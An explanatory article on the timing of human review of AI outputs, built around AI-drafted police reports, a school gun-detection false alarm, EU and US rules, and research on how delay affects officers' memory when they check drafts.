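# Timing requirements for human review of AI outputs

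## What a timing requirement for human review specifies

A timing requirement for human review specifies when a person with the authority to correct or reject an AI system's output must check it. Many laws, agency policies and company procedures now call for such a check on outputs such as police paperwork, insurance decisions and account suspensions, but fewer specify when it must happen. The check may come before the output takes effect, some days later, or only after somebody complains, and the timing often determines whether it prevents harm or only records it.

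In December 2025, an AI program that turns body-camera audio into police reports wrote a report for the police in Heber City, Utah, that said an officer had turned into a frog. *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (Axios, 2026) reported that the camera had picked up dialogue from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing at the scene. Reviewers are unlikely to miss an error like that. In a September 2024 memo obtained by GeekWire, a prosecutor in King County, Washington, described a less obvious error in an "otherwise excellent" report, which mentioned an officer who had never been at the scene. The prosecutor thought a reviewing officer on deadline could easily overlook it.

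A sentence like that has no effect until an officer signs the draft, which then goes to prosecutors and perhaps to court. The officer can check it an hour later or the next morning, and fixing the error takes a few keystrokes as long as the check comes before the signature.

A gun alert allows no such extra time. On 20 October 2025, detection software connected to the cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's crumpled chip bag for a gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) puts the alert at 7:04 p.m. and says three officials had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who according to The Banner did not know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, and police arrived at 7:23. The 16-year-old student recalled in WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system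 didn't discriminate based on color* that "like eight cop cars" pulled up and officers got out with guns pointed.

Checking that alert the next morning would have been useless. The review has to be quick, because every minute delays the police if the gun is real, and it has to finish before they set out, in case the gun is a chip bag. So "a human must review it" has to mean something like "before signing" for the report, and "within a minute or two, before anyone calls the police" for the alert. Kenwood's reviewers were fast and correct. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because the software had also notified administrators "for awareness purposes", and one of them could have the police called without waiting for the reviewers.

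### Before effect, after effect, on request

The review point is the step in a workflow at which human review must happen. There are three possibilities. Review before effect must be finished before anyone acts on the output. Review after effect happens after someone has acted on it, either within a set time or periodically. Review on request happens only if an affected person asks for it.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish review before effect from review after effect by whether a person can still intervene before that particular output takes effect. The speed of the review has little to do with this distinction. An office that holds all its decisions until a Friday batch review is reviewing before effect, even though Monday's cases wait for days, while a moderator who looks at an account ten seconds after the software has locked it is reviewing after effect.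 The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) treats the interval before an output takes effect as the stage where oversight can matter most, because intervention there can still stop the harm.

When review happens after an AI output has taken effect, the reviewer may reverse the individual decision, for example by restoring an account, or may only learn something that improves the system for the next person. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for instance, the reviewers are tutors who read records of students' chats with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. Their feedback may improve later answers, but it doesn't help a student who has already learned something false.

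EU rules for online platforms are an example of review on request. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on platform content, software may make the first decision and qualified staff get involved only afterwards (Verfassungsblog, 2025), when a user complains. This keeps costs low because most people never complain. But it also depends on people knowing that there is something to complain about, and EDPS warns that they may not realise a machine was involved in the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, combines two review points in a single article. It restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and where it permits them, it usually gives the person a right to ask for human intervention.

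Much of the literature describes human review in terms of loops instead. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. Baum and Laux find the spatial picture unhelpful and replace it with a causal test. Under their test, someone is in the loop, as a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop, as a switch, if the process runs by default and they can stop or change it.

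A scale of automation that engineering psychologists published in 2000 illustrates how timing requirements differ. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. The scale treats this as one more increment of machine authority, but if the reviewer is away, the computer does nothing at level five, while at level six the output takes effect without anyone having seen it.

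"In the loop" means that a human reviews an output before it takes effect. "On the loop" could mean review before or after. A veto window allows review before the output takes effect but doesn't guarantee it, while a weekly audit of logs comes afterward. "Over the loop" means review after the output takes effect, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that harm to individuals is discovered late under this arrangement. Review on request doesn't fit these terms well, since nobody is watching until someone complains.

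A timing requirement doesn't guarantee attention. A person who must click "approve" on every case still counts as a gate even if they click without thinking. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than such a reviewer. This seems right, though the argument rests mostly on definitions. For an individual case, it also holds only if the person on the loop can intervene before the output takes effect.

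### The parts of a timing rule

A complete timing rule has six parts. Suppose a city housing office uses an AI system to compare tenants' income records and draft notices that stop a rent subsidy.

| Part of the rule | The housing office's version |
|---|---|
| Event that starts the clock | The system places a draft notice in the review queue and logs the time |
| Review window | Three working days |
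| Who reviews | A caseworker who can reject the notice without a manager's permission |
| What the reviewer must see | The income records that disagree, the tenant's file and any recent letters from the tenant |
| What may not happen before review | The office sends no notice, changes no payment and puts no warning on the tenant's record |
| Lapse rule | The draft expires, the subsidy continues and a supervisor receives a report |

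The review window is the time between a starting event and the deadline. A poorly chosen starting event can easily make the rule ineffective. If the office had started the clock when a caseworker opens the draft notice, the notice could sit unopened for a month without breaching the rule.

The reviewer's authority matters more than their job title. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), calls for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. It also asks organisations to record the stage at which the reviewer comes in. Reviewers with formal authority may still fail to check decisions properly. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax data against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019. Employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but EDPS recounts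 that targets rewarded the number of notices and that many employees passed them on without proper review.

Banning action before review turns a deadline into a requirement to review outputs before they take effect. The ban also has to cover indirect routes. The housing office's version mentions the tenant's record because another department might read a warning there and act on it, much as the principal acted on the gun alert.

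The lapse rule determines what happens to an output that isn't reviewed by the deadline. Here the draft expires and the tenant keeps the money, so the city bears the cost of its own backlog. If the notice instead went out automatically on day four, the three-day window would be a chance to veto it, and the busiest weeks would produce the most unreviewed notices. Neither rule is always right, since letting an unreviewed gun alert expire could be more dangerous than sending it.

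Laws tend to specify some of these parts and leave others out. The EU's AI Act does this for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the organisation using the system may take "no action or decision" on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. This specifies who reviews and what must wait for the review. It sets no window, but the ban implies a lapse rule, since an unconfirmed match stays unusable. The two-person requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The article applies to these systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page.

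### Deadlines, answers and minutes per case

A deadline for the review is easy to confuse with two other times. One is the deadline for answering the affected person. If the housing office promises to answer appeals within 30 days, it could keep that promise by sending a form letter without a caseworker considering the appeal. It could also finish a real review on day two and not tell the tenant until day 30 that the subsidy is back.

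A timing requirement can also set a minimum time for each review. A three-day window allows only three minutes per notice if 420 notices arrive together for one caseworker who works seven hours a day, takes no breaks and does no other work. EDPS observes that the time a reviewer needs depends on the question, since confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a traffic offence.

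The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) addresses reviewers' workload but doesn't set a number of minutes. It recommends a maximum quota for each shift, no other duties during oversight work, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. A quota is probably easier to enforce than a minimum review time, since a reviewer can satisfy a minimum by leaving the case open on the screen, but meeting either requirement doesn't show that anyone read the file.

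### Reversibility, automation bias and false alarms

Whether a late review is good enough depends largely on reversibility, meaning how far a correction can put the affected person back where they would have been. Restoring a database entry is easy. The EDPS briefing gives a harder case, in which police arrest someone a system has picked out and release them after a human assessment that comes too late to prevent the arrest.

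The AI Act contains a legal test for reversibility. When the European Commission considers adding a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list, it must weigh whether outcomes are "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available. Under *Article 7*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. If timing rules used the same test, it would push many outputs towards review before they take effect.

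An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorted decisions into four levels: "reversible and brief", "likely reversible and short-term", "difficult to reverse", and "irreversible and perpetual". The government could issue decisions at the two lower levels without direct human involvement, but a human had to make the final decision at the two higher levels. In the May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, duration and reversibility still count towards the level, and higher levels still require more human involvement.

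A decision can also be fully reversed only for a limited time. The housing office can restore a stopped subsidy without harming the tenant until the rent is due. After that, it can repay the money but may not be able to stop the eviction.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Article 14 of the AI Act names this bias and requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that helps overseers stay aware of it. Reviewing an output before it takes effect achieves little if the reviewer accepts everything. Experimental evidence of the bias includes a 2023 study, cited by EDPS, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms significantly less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

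A false alarm is an alert about something that is not there, like the gun at Kenwood. A miss is the opposite error, when a gun is there but the software issues no alert. If a rule starts the clock when an alert appears, reviewers can catch only false alarms, because a miss gives them nothing to review. Reviewers also make both errors, and a hurried reviewer may cancel a true alert.

### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

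Misses, and patterns too faint to show in any single case, need a different kind of review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework paper, defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce an AI system's risks sufficiently for a specific task. People monitor the system and intervene when necessary. The paper divides this work into at least three layers.

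Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight deals with the system itself, as when a designer watches for "drift", a gradual change in the model's performance, across many scans and eventually retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, as when a hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. The paper also describes this last layer as monitoring in real time, although the example seems much slower.

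An appendix uses the example of hiring software that scores recorded job interviews. A hiring manager checks whether poor audio has garbled an applicant's transcript and can ignore the score. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of whole groups of applicants, which the manager could hardly see by reviewing one interview at a time. Compliance officers judge whether the problems reported to them amount to unfairness. People in each layer of review warn those in the others, so a manager's correction can lead to a repair a month later.

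Real-time oversight corresponds to review before an output takes effect, and systemic oversight mostly to review afterward. A regulator can require both for the same output. None of the three layers of oversight begins with a complaint from the affected person, so rules need to provide for review on request separately.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer collects cues until the evidence justifies stepping in. A cue has to arrive early enough before the failure and stay in view long enough for a person to notice it. People are also poor at watching passively for long periods, which counts against any rule that relies on someone watching a dashboard in case a veto is needed.

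The evidence for the framework is modest. The paper's authors, working in sub-teams, filled in its template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. They found that this exposed gaps, such as two overseers in the hiring case who might each leave the job to the other, but they did not measure whether using the template reduced harm. The template has entries for how often monitoring happens and whether an intervention is immediate, scheduled or conditional on an event, but none for a review deadline or what happens to the output when the deadline passes.

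## AI-drafted police reports and review before signing

In the United States, an officer's written report of an incident often decides the outcome of a case. Prosecutors use it to choose charges and negotiate pleas. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, note that nearly all US convictions come from guilty pleas, so the report is often the main account anyone relies on.

Several companies now sell software that writes the first draft of a police report. The most popular product is Draft One, from Axon, which also makes Tasers and body cameras. Hundreds of US police departments use it, and Truleo sells a rival. An officer still has to read and sign the draft, so this is a case of review before effect. In theory it is an easy case, because the person who checks the draft was at the scene.

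### From the camera to the courtroom

An officer uploads a body-camera recording, software transcribes the audio, and a language model drafts a narrative from the transcript alone. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), a California legislative analysis, the tools can't interpret what the video shows, so an officer who wants the draft to mention a broken window should say "broken window" aloud at the scene.

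The officer picks a category, such as traffic violation or domestic incident, and gets a draft with brackets to fill in. The officer edits the text, signs it and sends it to the department's records system. Some departments also require a supervisor's approval. A prosecutor reads the report next, and a judge and a defence lawyer may read it later.

Some errors come from the audio. The frog in the Heber City draft came from a film playing in the room. Other errors arise when the model turns speech into prose. Jason Lucas, a detective in Oklahoma City, has defended the drafts, saying "Everything the AI-generated report says was heard; it's not creating evidence." The committee's analysis rejects this because the model also infers what probably belongs in a report and may connect unrelated things. In its medical example, a similar tool described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug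 user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard.

In October 2026, Australia's ABC reported a more worrying error than the frog. As Fradella and White recount it, a Draft One report stated that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the recording the woman said there were "no threats or anything like that". An officer caught the mistake while testing the software on a past case, so it did no damage. But the false sentence was fluent and plausible, so a reviewer could have caught it only by checking the recording or remembering the conversation well.

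The officer's edit is the best chance to catch an error. Later reviewers are less likely to notice one. A supervisor or prosecutor who wasn't there can spot an absurd error, such as a frog in the report, but a reversed statement about threats still reads plausibly. A defence lawyer has every reason to compare the report with the footage, but by then the client may have spent days in jail or be weighing a plea offer. For the defendant, this late check works much like review on request, because someone has to suspect an error before anyone looks for it.

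Correcting a signed report also means admitting that an officer vouched for something false. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worries that AI gives officers an easy excuse. An officer whose testimony contradicts the report can pass off a lie as carelessness by saying "the AI wrote that and I didn't edit well enough".

### What California and Utah require

California's SB 524 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the state's Penal Code. FindLaw publishes the section in full. Utah enacted section 53-25-902 of its code in 2025. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a bill also known as SB 205, contains that section's wording and proposed changes to it.

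| | California | Utah, before SB 205 |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer attests | That they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct | That they read and reviewed the report for accuracy |
| Disclosure | The name of each AI program, and a set sentence stating that AI wrote all or part of the report | A disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content |
| First draft | The agency keeps it as long as it keeps the official report | No requirement |
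| Audit trail | Who used the AI, and which recordings went into the report | No requirement |
| Hours allowed for review | None given | None given |

Both laws tie the review to the signature or certification and set no deadline, so an officer could sign five minutes or five weeks after the draft appears and still comply. For most reports the missing deadline does little harm, because California also provides that an AI draft is not an officer's statement. If nobody signs, the draft never becomes the official report, so no separate rule is needed to make it lapse. Officers do forget details while a draft waits, which is a separate reason to set a deadline.

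The bigger gap is that neither law mentions replaying the recording. An officer who reads the draft once, finds nothing odd and signs has arguably reviewed it under both laws. In California, the officer also vouches for the facts, which makes a mistake more serious for the officer but doesn't add a step to the review.

California's rule on first drafts lets later readers see what the software wrote and what the officer changed. It also conflicts with how Draft One worked when the legislature passed the bill. In remarks that EFF published, an Axon representative said that if officers paste the text into another company's records system and close the browser tab, the draft is "gone". In Aurora, Colorado, for example, a police spokesman told Westword (2025) that an officer typically copies the draft into a Word document, edits it there and then transfers it to the records system. An officer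 who copies only the narrative can leave the AI disclaimer behind, on purpose or by accident, and the next reader would have little reason to suspect that AI drafted the report.

Axon has argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. EFF replied that a word processor's drafts all come from one author, while Axon's Draft One generates text that the officer then edits, so there are two records to keep. EFF has the better argument, because without the first draft, a court that finds a false sentence can't tell whether the software wrote it and the officer missed it, or the officer typed it.

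Senator Jesse Arreguín, who wrote the bill, said that products already had a disclosure footer, an audit trail and saved recordings. EFF said Draft One would not comply. Both statements can be true, because the senator's list didn't include saving the first draft. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and the state's police chiefs' association and a large officers' association opposed it. The July 2025 version required a disclosure on every page, but the legislature softened this slightly in the final law, which also accepts a disclosure in the body of the text.

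Utah's SB 205 deals with the controls inside the software. Its second substitute, from late February 2026, gives 6 May 2026 as the effective date. It would have each agency list the "oversight or safeguard" settings in its AI tools and state whether it requires each one, leaves it unused or lets employees turn it off. The examples in the bill resemble controls that Axon offers with Draft One:

- a minimum amount of human editing before an officer can mark a report complete
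- an acknowledgment that AI drafted the document
- obvious errors that the software inserts into drafts
- limits on the types of crime for which officers may use the tool

The bill would not require agencies to turn on any of these. It would require most agencies to publish their choices online and update the page within 30 days of a change, but it sets no deadline for an officer to review a draft.

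Minimum editing looks like the weakest of these settings because an officer can satisfy it by rewording a few sentences, and it creates pointless work when the draft is good. Fradella and White report that officers in a pilot in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of a narrative themselves, but that figure alone can't show whether anyone checked the other 90%.

Inserting errors into drafts is a better idea because it exposes officers who sign without reading, but it won't expose those who read the draft and never compare it with the recording. A planted giraffe is much easier to notice than a sentence that reverses what someone said, as happened to the woman in the Australian case.

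Limiting the software to certain types of crime may do more for safety than either. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) says that Oklahoma City's police, who were early users, used it only for incidents without an arrest. In those cases nobody is in custody waiting for the report, so the review can take until the next day.

### The 48-hour rule after an arrest

US police need probable cause to arrest someone, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. When they make an arrest without a warrant, no judge has yet considered those grounds, so the Constitution requires a judge to rule on them promptly if the person is to stay in custody. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a ruling within 48 hours is generally prompt enough.

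A decision made within 48 hours can still come too late if the police delayed it without good reason, for example to look for evidence that would justify the arrest after the fact. After 48 hours, the government has to show an emergency or some other extraordinary circumstance, and a weekend doesn't count as one. States can set stricter limits. Arizona's court rules, for example, require a first appearance within 24 hours of arrest.

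This timing requirement for a judge's review of an arrest has most of the elements that rules about AI tend to lack. The 48-hour window starts at the arrest, and a missed deadline counts against the government. The judge usually decides from written statements, without hearing the defence.

An AI draft can have its largest effect before the report is final. Suppose an officer makes an arrest at 11 p.m., pastes the AI narrative into a probable cause statement and sends it to the court at 4 a.m. The full report might wait another day for a supervisor. If the department requires review only before the report enters the official record, the review can comply with the policy and still come after a judge has relied on the text. California's law doesn't explicitly address this situation, because it defines the official report as the final signed version and doesn't mention probable cause statements.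 A safer rule would require the officer to finish checking any AI-written text before it goes to a court, whatever document it appears in.

In two Arizona cases from November 2026, Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, had to consider AI-assisted police statements. In one, a state trooper had arrested a driver on 29 October for allegedly driving drunk at about 100 miles an hour. The trooper's statement ended with a note that Truleo's AI had helped to write it and that the content reflected "the officer's own observations and recollections". Fenzel wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had authored the allegations (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). He could not determine probable cause, so he released the driver.

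According to its lawyer's statement in ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the trooper's department requires troopers to compare the draft with the body-camera footage and other evidence, verify times, names, locations and actions, and correct any errors before submitting a report. A supervisor must then review the report before it joins the official record. This is much more than the California and Utah statutes require, though the lawyer did not mention a number of hours.

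None of that helped in court, because the commissioner could learn from the trooper's note where the facts came from but not whether anyone had compared the draft with the footage. If the trooper did check the draft, a sentence describing the check might have been enough, although Fenzel didn't promise that. The order released the driver but left prosecutors free to pursue the case. Henderson reports that the driver then failed to appear on his next court date, 12 November.

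The second case is weaker evidence that courts are rejecting AI reports. Police in Gilbert, a Phoenix suburb, arrested a woman on 12 November after a family dispute involving a knife. The officer disclosed using Draft One and said they had reviewed and edited the text. According to Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony charge, mainly because the narrative included no specific threats or movement towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for the misdemeanours but gave the evidence limited weight because the officer hadn't explained how much the AI contributed.

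Local prosecutors had already tried to solve the disclosure problem. Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, reported on an email dated 10 November from the Maricopa County Attorney's Office to police agencies. The office admitted that it didn't know exactly what judges wanted and offered a template in which officers would declare that they used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for things like grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from their own investigation.

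An officer who used Draft One probably could not sign that truthfully, because the software writes the first account from the audio, including the facts. The template suits an officer who wrote a narrative and then asked for help with the grammar. When software drafts the narrative, a court would learn more from a statement of which program wrote the first version, what the officer compared it with, and when the officer finished.

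### Time saved and time left for checking

Police departments buy these tools mainly to save time. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that many officers spend hours a day on reports and that US departments can't fill their vacancies. When KQED interviewed the police chief of East Palo Alto, California, his department was eight officers short of its budgeted 36 and paying about $40,000 a year for Draft One. He said the software was a win if it sped up reports "without compromising accuracy".

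*No man's hand* (Adams et al., 2024), a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports, found that officers with the AI tool didn't finish their reports any faster than officers without it. The civil liberties group ACLU (2024) cited the trial in a white paper against AI-drafted reports, and the California committee described it as the only randomised test of the claim that AI saves officers time. The trial covered one police department and 2024 software, so it can't rule out savings elsewhere or with newer models. In a later post, the ACLU argued that recent work by criminologists adds to the doubts about how much the technology helps police.

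Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. The deputy chief said the department had hoped it would save officers significant time, but it hadn't. EFF reported that this was partly because reviewing the drafts used up some of the time officers saved by not writing them. The department was judging its own trial, without a randomised comparison, but its finding agrees with the experiment.

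Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes a Forbes investigation of Form One, a newer Axon tool for filling in forms, which police in Lafayette had tested for seven months. Officers complained in emails that the tool got names and number plates wrong, even when people had stated them clearly on camera. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds by hand now took three minutes because of the corrections. The emails show that these officers were checking the output, but not how often the tool worked well.

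A department may find it hard to save time with AI drafts and still check them properly. Fradella and White, citing the randomised trial, report that officers spent nearly an hour writing each report. Axon has claimed that Draft One halves writing time, which would leave less than 30 minutes. Replaying the whole recording of a 40-minute incident at normal speed would take longer than that, even before the officer made any corrections. The officer can skip to the important parts or play it faster, but a policy like the Arizona troopers' will take up much of the promised saving on any long incident. The drafts that take longest to check may also be those that most need checking, since customer reports quoted by the ACLU suggest that Draft One "performs worse with longer interviews, pursuits, and traffic accidents".

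Pressure to save time probably shortens the review in some departments, but the evidence is indirect. The randomised trial timed whole reports, so it can't separate reading from typing. It found no time savings, which could be good news if the reason is that officers were checking carefully. A department that reports very large savings should be able to account for the time its officers spend checking.

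Existing deadlines add to the pressure. Many US departments require officers to submit their reports before going off duty unless a supervisor lets them finish later. This rule gets the report written while the officer still remembers the incident, but it reserves no time for checking the AI's part. An officer who makes an arrest 20 minutes before the end of a shift has 20 minutes for all the remaining work, including that check, or needs permission to finish later. A department that adopts AI drafts could keep the rule but automatically let officers finish later when the recording is longer than the time left in the shift.

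### Prosecutors' answers

Prosecutors read these reports soon after the police sign them, and they disagree about how to handle them. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, took the strictest position. In the September 2024 memo that warned about the officer who was never at the scene, the office also announced that it would not accept any police narrative written with AI help. Chief deputy Daniel Clark, who wrote the memo, was hopeful that such reports would soon become reliable. Axon told GeekWire that agencies have "various considerations" when they adopt new technology and that the company offers them resources.

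Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, was less strict two years later. Its prosecutor advised police to "be cautious", according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026). Maricopa County is more permissive still. In its email, the county assumes that officers will use AI and tries to make the results acceptable to a judge. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), a brief for district attorneys, leaves the policy to each office but warns that no independent party has evaluated the products.

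The ACLU argues that some problems with AI-drafted police reports, such as the way a draft can contaminate an officer's memory, are "not even theoretically solvable". If the ACLU is right, review before signing has a built-in weakness, because reading the draft can change the memory the officer checks it against. The recording stays the same, which is a strong reason to require officers to check the draft against the footage too, at least for the facts that support an arrest or a charge.

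Police departments generally answer that the officer remains responsible. A spokeswoman for the police in Boulder, Colorado, told Westword that officers are responsible for a report's content whether or not they use Draft One. That is true, and California's signature rule makes it explicit. But this responsibility mostly matters after somebody has found an error, and EFF expects many officers to defer to the software.

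A ban like King County's doesn't depend on how well officers review AI drafts, but it works only if prosecutors can recognise an AI-written narrative. EFF's investigation of Draft One found that it is often impossible to tell which parts of a finished report the software wrote. If officers paste the text into another system and the first draft isn't kept, prosecutors have to rely on the officer's account of what the software wrote.

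## How delay affects an officer's check of a draft report

An officer who checks an AI-drafted report is also a witness to the incident, and for some facts the officer's memory is the only check. A prosecutor can replay the recording to hear what someone said. But if a man passed a bag to a friend outside the camera's view and nobody mentioned it aloud, only an officer who saw it can notice that the draft leaves it out. Neither California's nor Utah's law sets a deadline for the officer's check, so the officer may be relying on a memory that is an hour old or a month old.

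Body cameras miss a good deal of what happens. The US Department of Justice's *Officer Review of Body-Worn Camera Recordings After an Incident*, a review of research and policy, notes that officers sometimes switch the camera on late, that their arms can block the lens when they aim a gun, and that a chest-mounted camera doesn't turn with the head. AI drafts based only on the audio miss more, because they don't use the video.

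A camera also does not record what the officer believed. Claremont Graduate University's *Using Virtual Reality to Shed Light on the Provocative Subject* gives an example based on the work of Kathy Pezdek, a psychologist there. A suspect on a dark street pulls out a phone, and the officer takes it for a gun and draws. The footage shows only a phone. The officer's belief matters legally because in *Graham v. Connor* (1989) the Supreme Court held that courts must judge force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight.

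### How much people forget

In *The effects of delay on objective memory and on the subjective experience* (Raz Groman and Sadeh, 2025), participants studied lists of words, each shown over a picture of a sea or a forest. They recalled about 8.5 words shortly afterwards and 5 after a day, a drop of roughly 40%. They also remembered less of the context. For the words they recalled correctly, they named the right picture 82% of the time at first and 68% a day later.

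Eyewitness experiments model an arrest better than word lists do, though they mostly use longer delays. In *Look into my eyes*, witnesses interviewed after one day gave about 68 correct details, while a separate group interviewed after six weeks gave 37. The number of wrong details hardly differed, at about five and six. In *Do witnesses of functional/dissociative seizures recall them accurately?*, people who had watched a seizure correctly reported about two-thirds of its features straight away, 59% after two weeks and 53% after seven weeks. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so an officer who feels sure of a draft may still be wrong.

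In these studies, people mostly forgot true details and added few false ones. An officer who has forgotten a detail can't rely on memory to recognize a false sentence about it. Omissions are probably even harder to catch, since nothing in the draft reminds the officer of what is missing.

But checking a text is easier than recalling an event unaided. In *Decoding episodic autobiographical memory in naturalistic virtual reality*, 30 participants could recall about 54% of events a month later but recognised 88%. An officer may therefore recognise a true sentence long after they can no longer write it from memory. The 88% figure doesn't measure the separate skill of rejecting a false sentence that sounds right.

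The same participants recalled about 16 of the 30 events immediately, after a week and after a month. Perhaps the first attempt helped to preserve what they remembered. In *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, people gave the fewest correct details over two interviews when the first took place a week after the event, which fits that explanation. But early questioning made no difference in the seizure study. Porter, Ready and Alpert (2018), in *Officer-involved shootings*, also warn that early questions can strengthen memory for the details asked about but weaken it for others.

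US police have often heard the opposite advice, to wait. The International Association of Chiefs of Police suggested in 2013 that officers' memories often benefit from "at least one sleep cycle" before an interview. Lexipol's *Critical Incident Interviews* says the association later recommended waiting 48 to 72 hours after a shooting. McClure (2020) cites critical reviews which found that nobody had properly tested the idea, and notes that it contradicts a large body of memory research. Pezdek (2023), in *Principles for Developing a Body-Worn Camera Policy for Police Officers*, calls the sleep advice a myth and recommends taking a thorough account within 24 hours. There may be humane reasons to let an officer rest after a shooting, but they don't apply to routine reports, such as one about shoplifting.

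Most departments must choose between having officers check a report an hour after an incident and at the end of the shift, but none of these figures covers the hours in between. The size of the loss over those hours is unknown for police work. Similar calls later in the shift could make it worse, because memories of similar events can interfere with each other.

### Watching the footage first or writing first

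For a decade, researchers have studied the related question of whether officers should watch their body-camera footage before writing their reports. The Department of Justice report describes the main experiments.

Pezdek and two colleagues put 61 officers through two scenarios in a shooting simulator. The officers answered questions immediately and again a short time later, and some of them watched the footage of one scenario in between. Watching generally made their answers more accurate, but officers who watched also added new information and dropped more of what they had first reported. In a second experiment, watching several times brought no further improvement.

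Boivin and Gendron had 362 police recruits take part in a simulated use of force and then write a report. Half wore cameras, and half of those could watch their recordings. The recruits who watched made fewer factual errors. A smaller study of 51 officers found no significant difference in accuracy, though those who watched gave more details.

Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), in *Law and (rec)order*, measured what people lose by watching footage of an event they witnessed. They showed 97 students a theft in virtual reality while a virtual camera recorded from each student's chest. The students' heads were turned an average of 38 degrees from their chests, so they saw things the camera missed. A week later, half wrote a statement. Then half of all the students watched their own footage and the rest watched a nature film. Afterwards, those who had already written a statement revised it,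 and the others wrote one.

The students who watched their footage gave between 42 and 47 correct details on average, against 29 for the others, and made about one error instead of three. But only 4% of their correct details were things the camera hadn't recorded, compared with 8% in the other group. Those who had already written a statement then deleted an average of about two correct details each, mostly ones the camera had missed, though the number varied widely. According to the University of Sydney (2020), one participant removed everything about a drug deal to make the statement consistent with the footage.

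Students who watched the recording after writing added about ten correct details and deleted two. This is less helpful to a court than it looks, because the added details were on the recording anyway, while the deleted ones might exist nowhere else.

Writing first didn't stop the students from deleting them, but it left an earlier version that still contained them. The benefit of writing first therefore depends on keeping that version.

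The best evidence on whether officers should write a report before or after watching body-camera footage comes from an experiment with 102 Dutch police officers. The officers attended a staged emergency in pairs, and one of each pair wrote a report before watching the footage while the other watched first. The two groups' reports didn't differ significantly in detail or accuracy. When the officers who had written first watched the footage and revised their reports, both detail and accuracy improved. Two of the researchers, Vredeveldt and Kesteloo, recommend writing first and then watching and revising in *Allow officers to watch BWC footage after writing an initial report*, with the initial report kept and each change marked with the point in the footage that prompted it.

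Police policy has moved in this direction for serious incidents. In a 2023 survey of 156 US agencies, 56% let officers watch the footage before giving a statement about a critical incident, such as a shooting, down from roughly 92% a decade earlier. But for routine reports, 89% to 99% of agencies in a federal camera programme let officers watch first in each year from 2015 to 2020. AI drafting tools are mainly for routine reports, so most officers who use them probably work under rules that don't protect their first account.

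### When the officer reads an AI draft instead

An AI draft can contain things that never happened, whereas footage records what happened in front of the camera. The improvements in the body-camera experiments therefore may not apply to drafts, and the memory problems could be worse.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far, in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. They gave 432 participants an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The report with misinformation significantly impaired participants' memory and influenced how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

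Actively looking for errors and watching body-camera footage both reduced the damage. The paper calls these safeguards "largely effective", but the team's conference summary, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as partial. The participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was there presumably remembers it better, so the effect on officers could be smaller.

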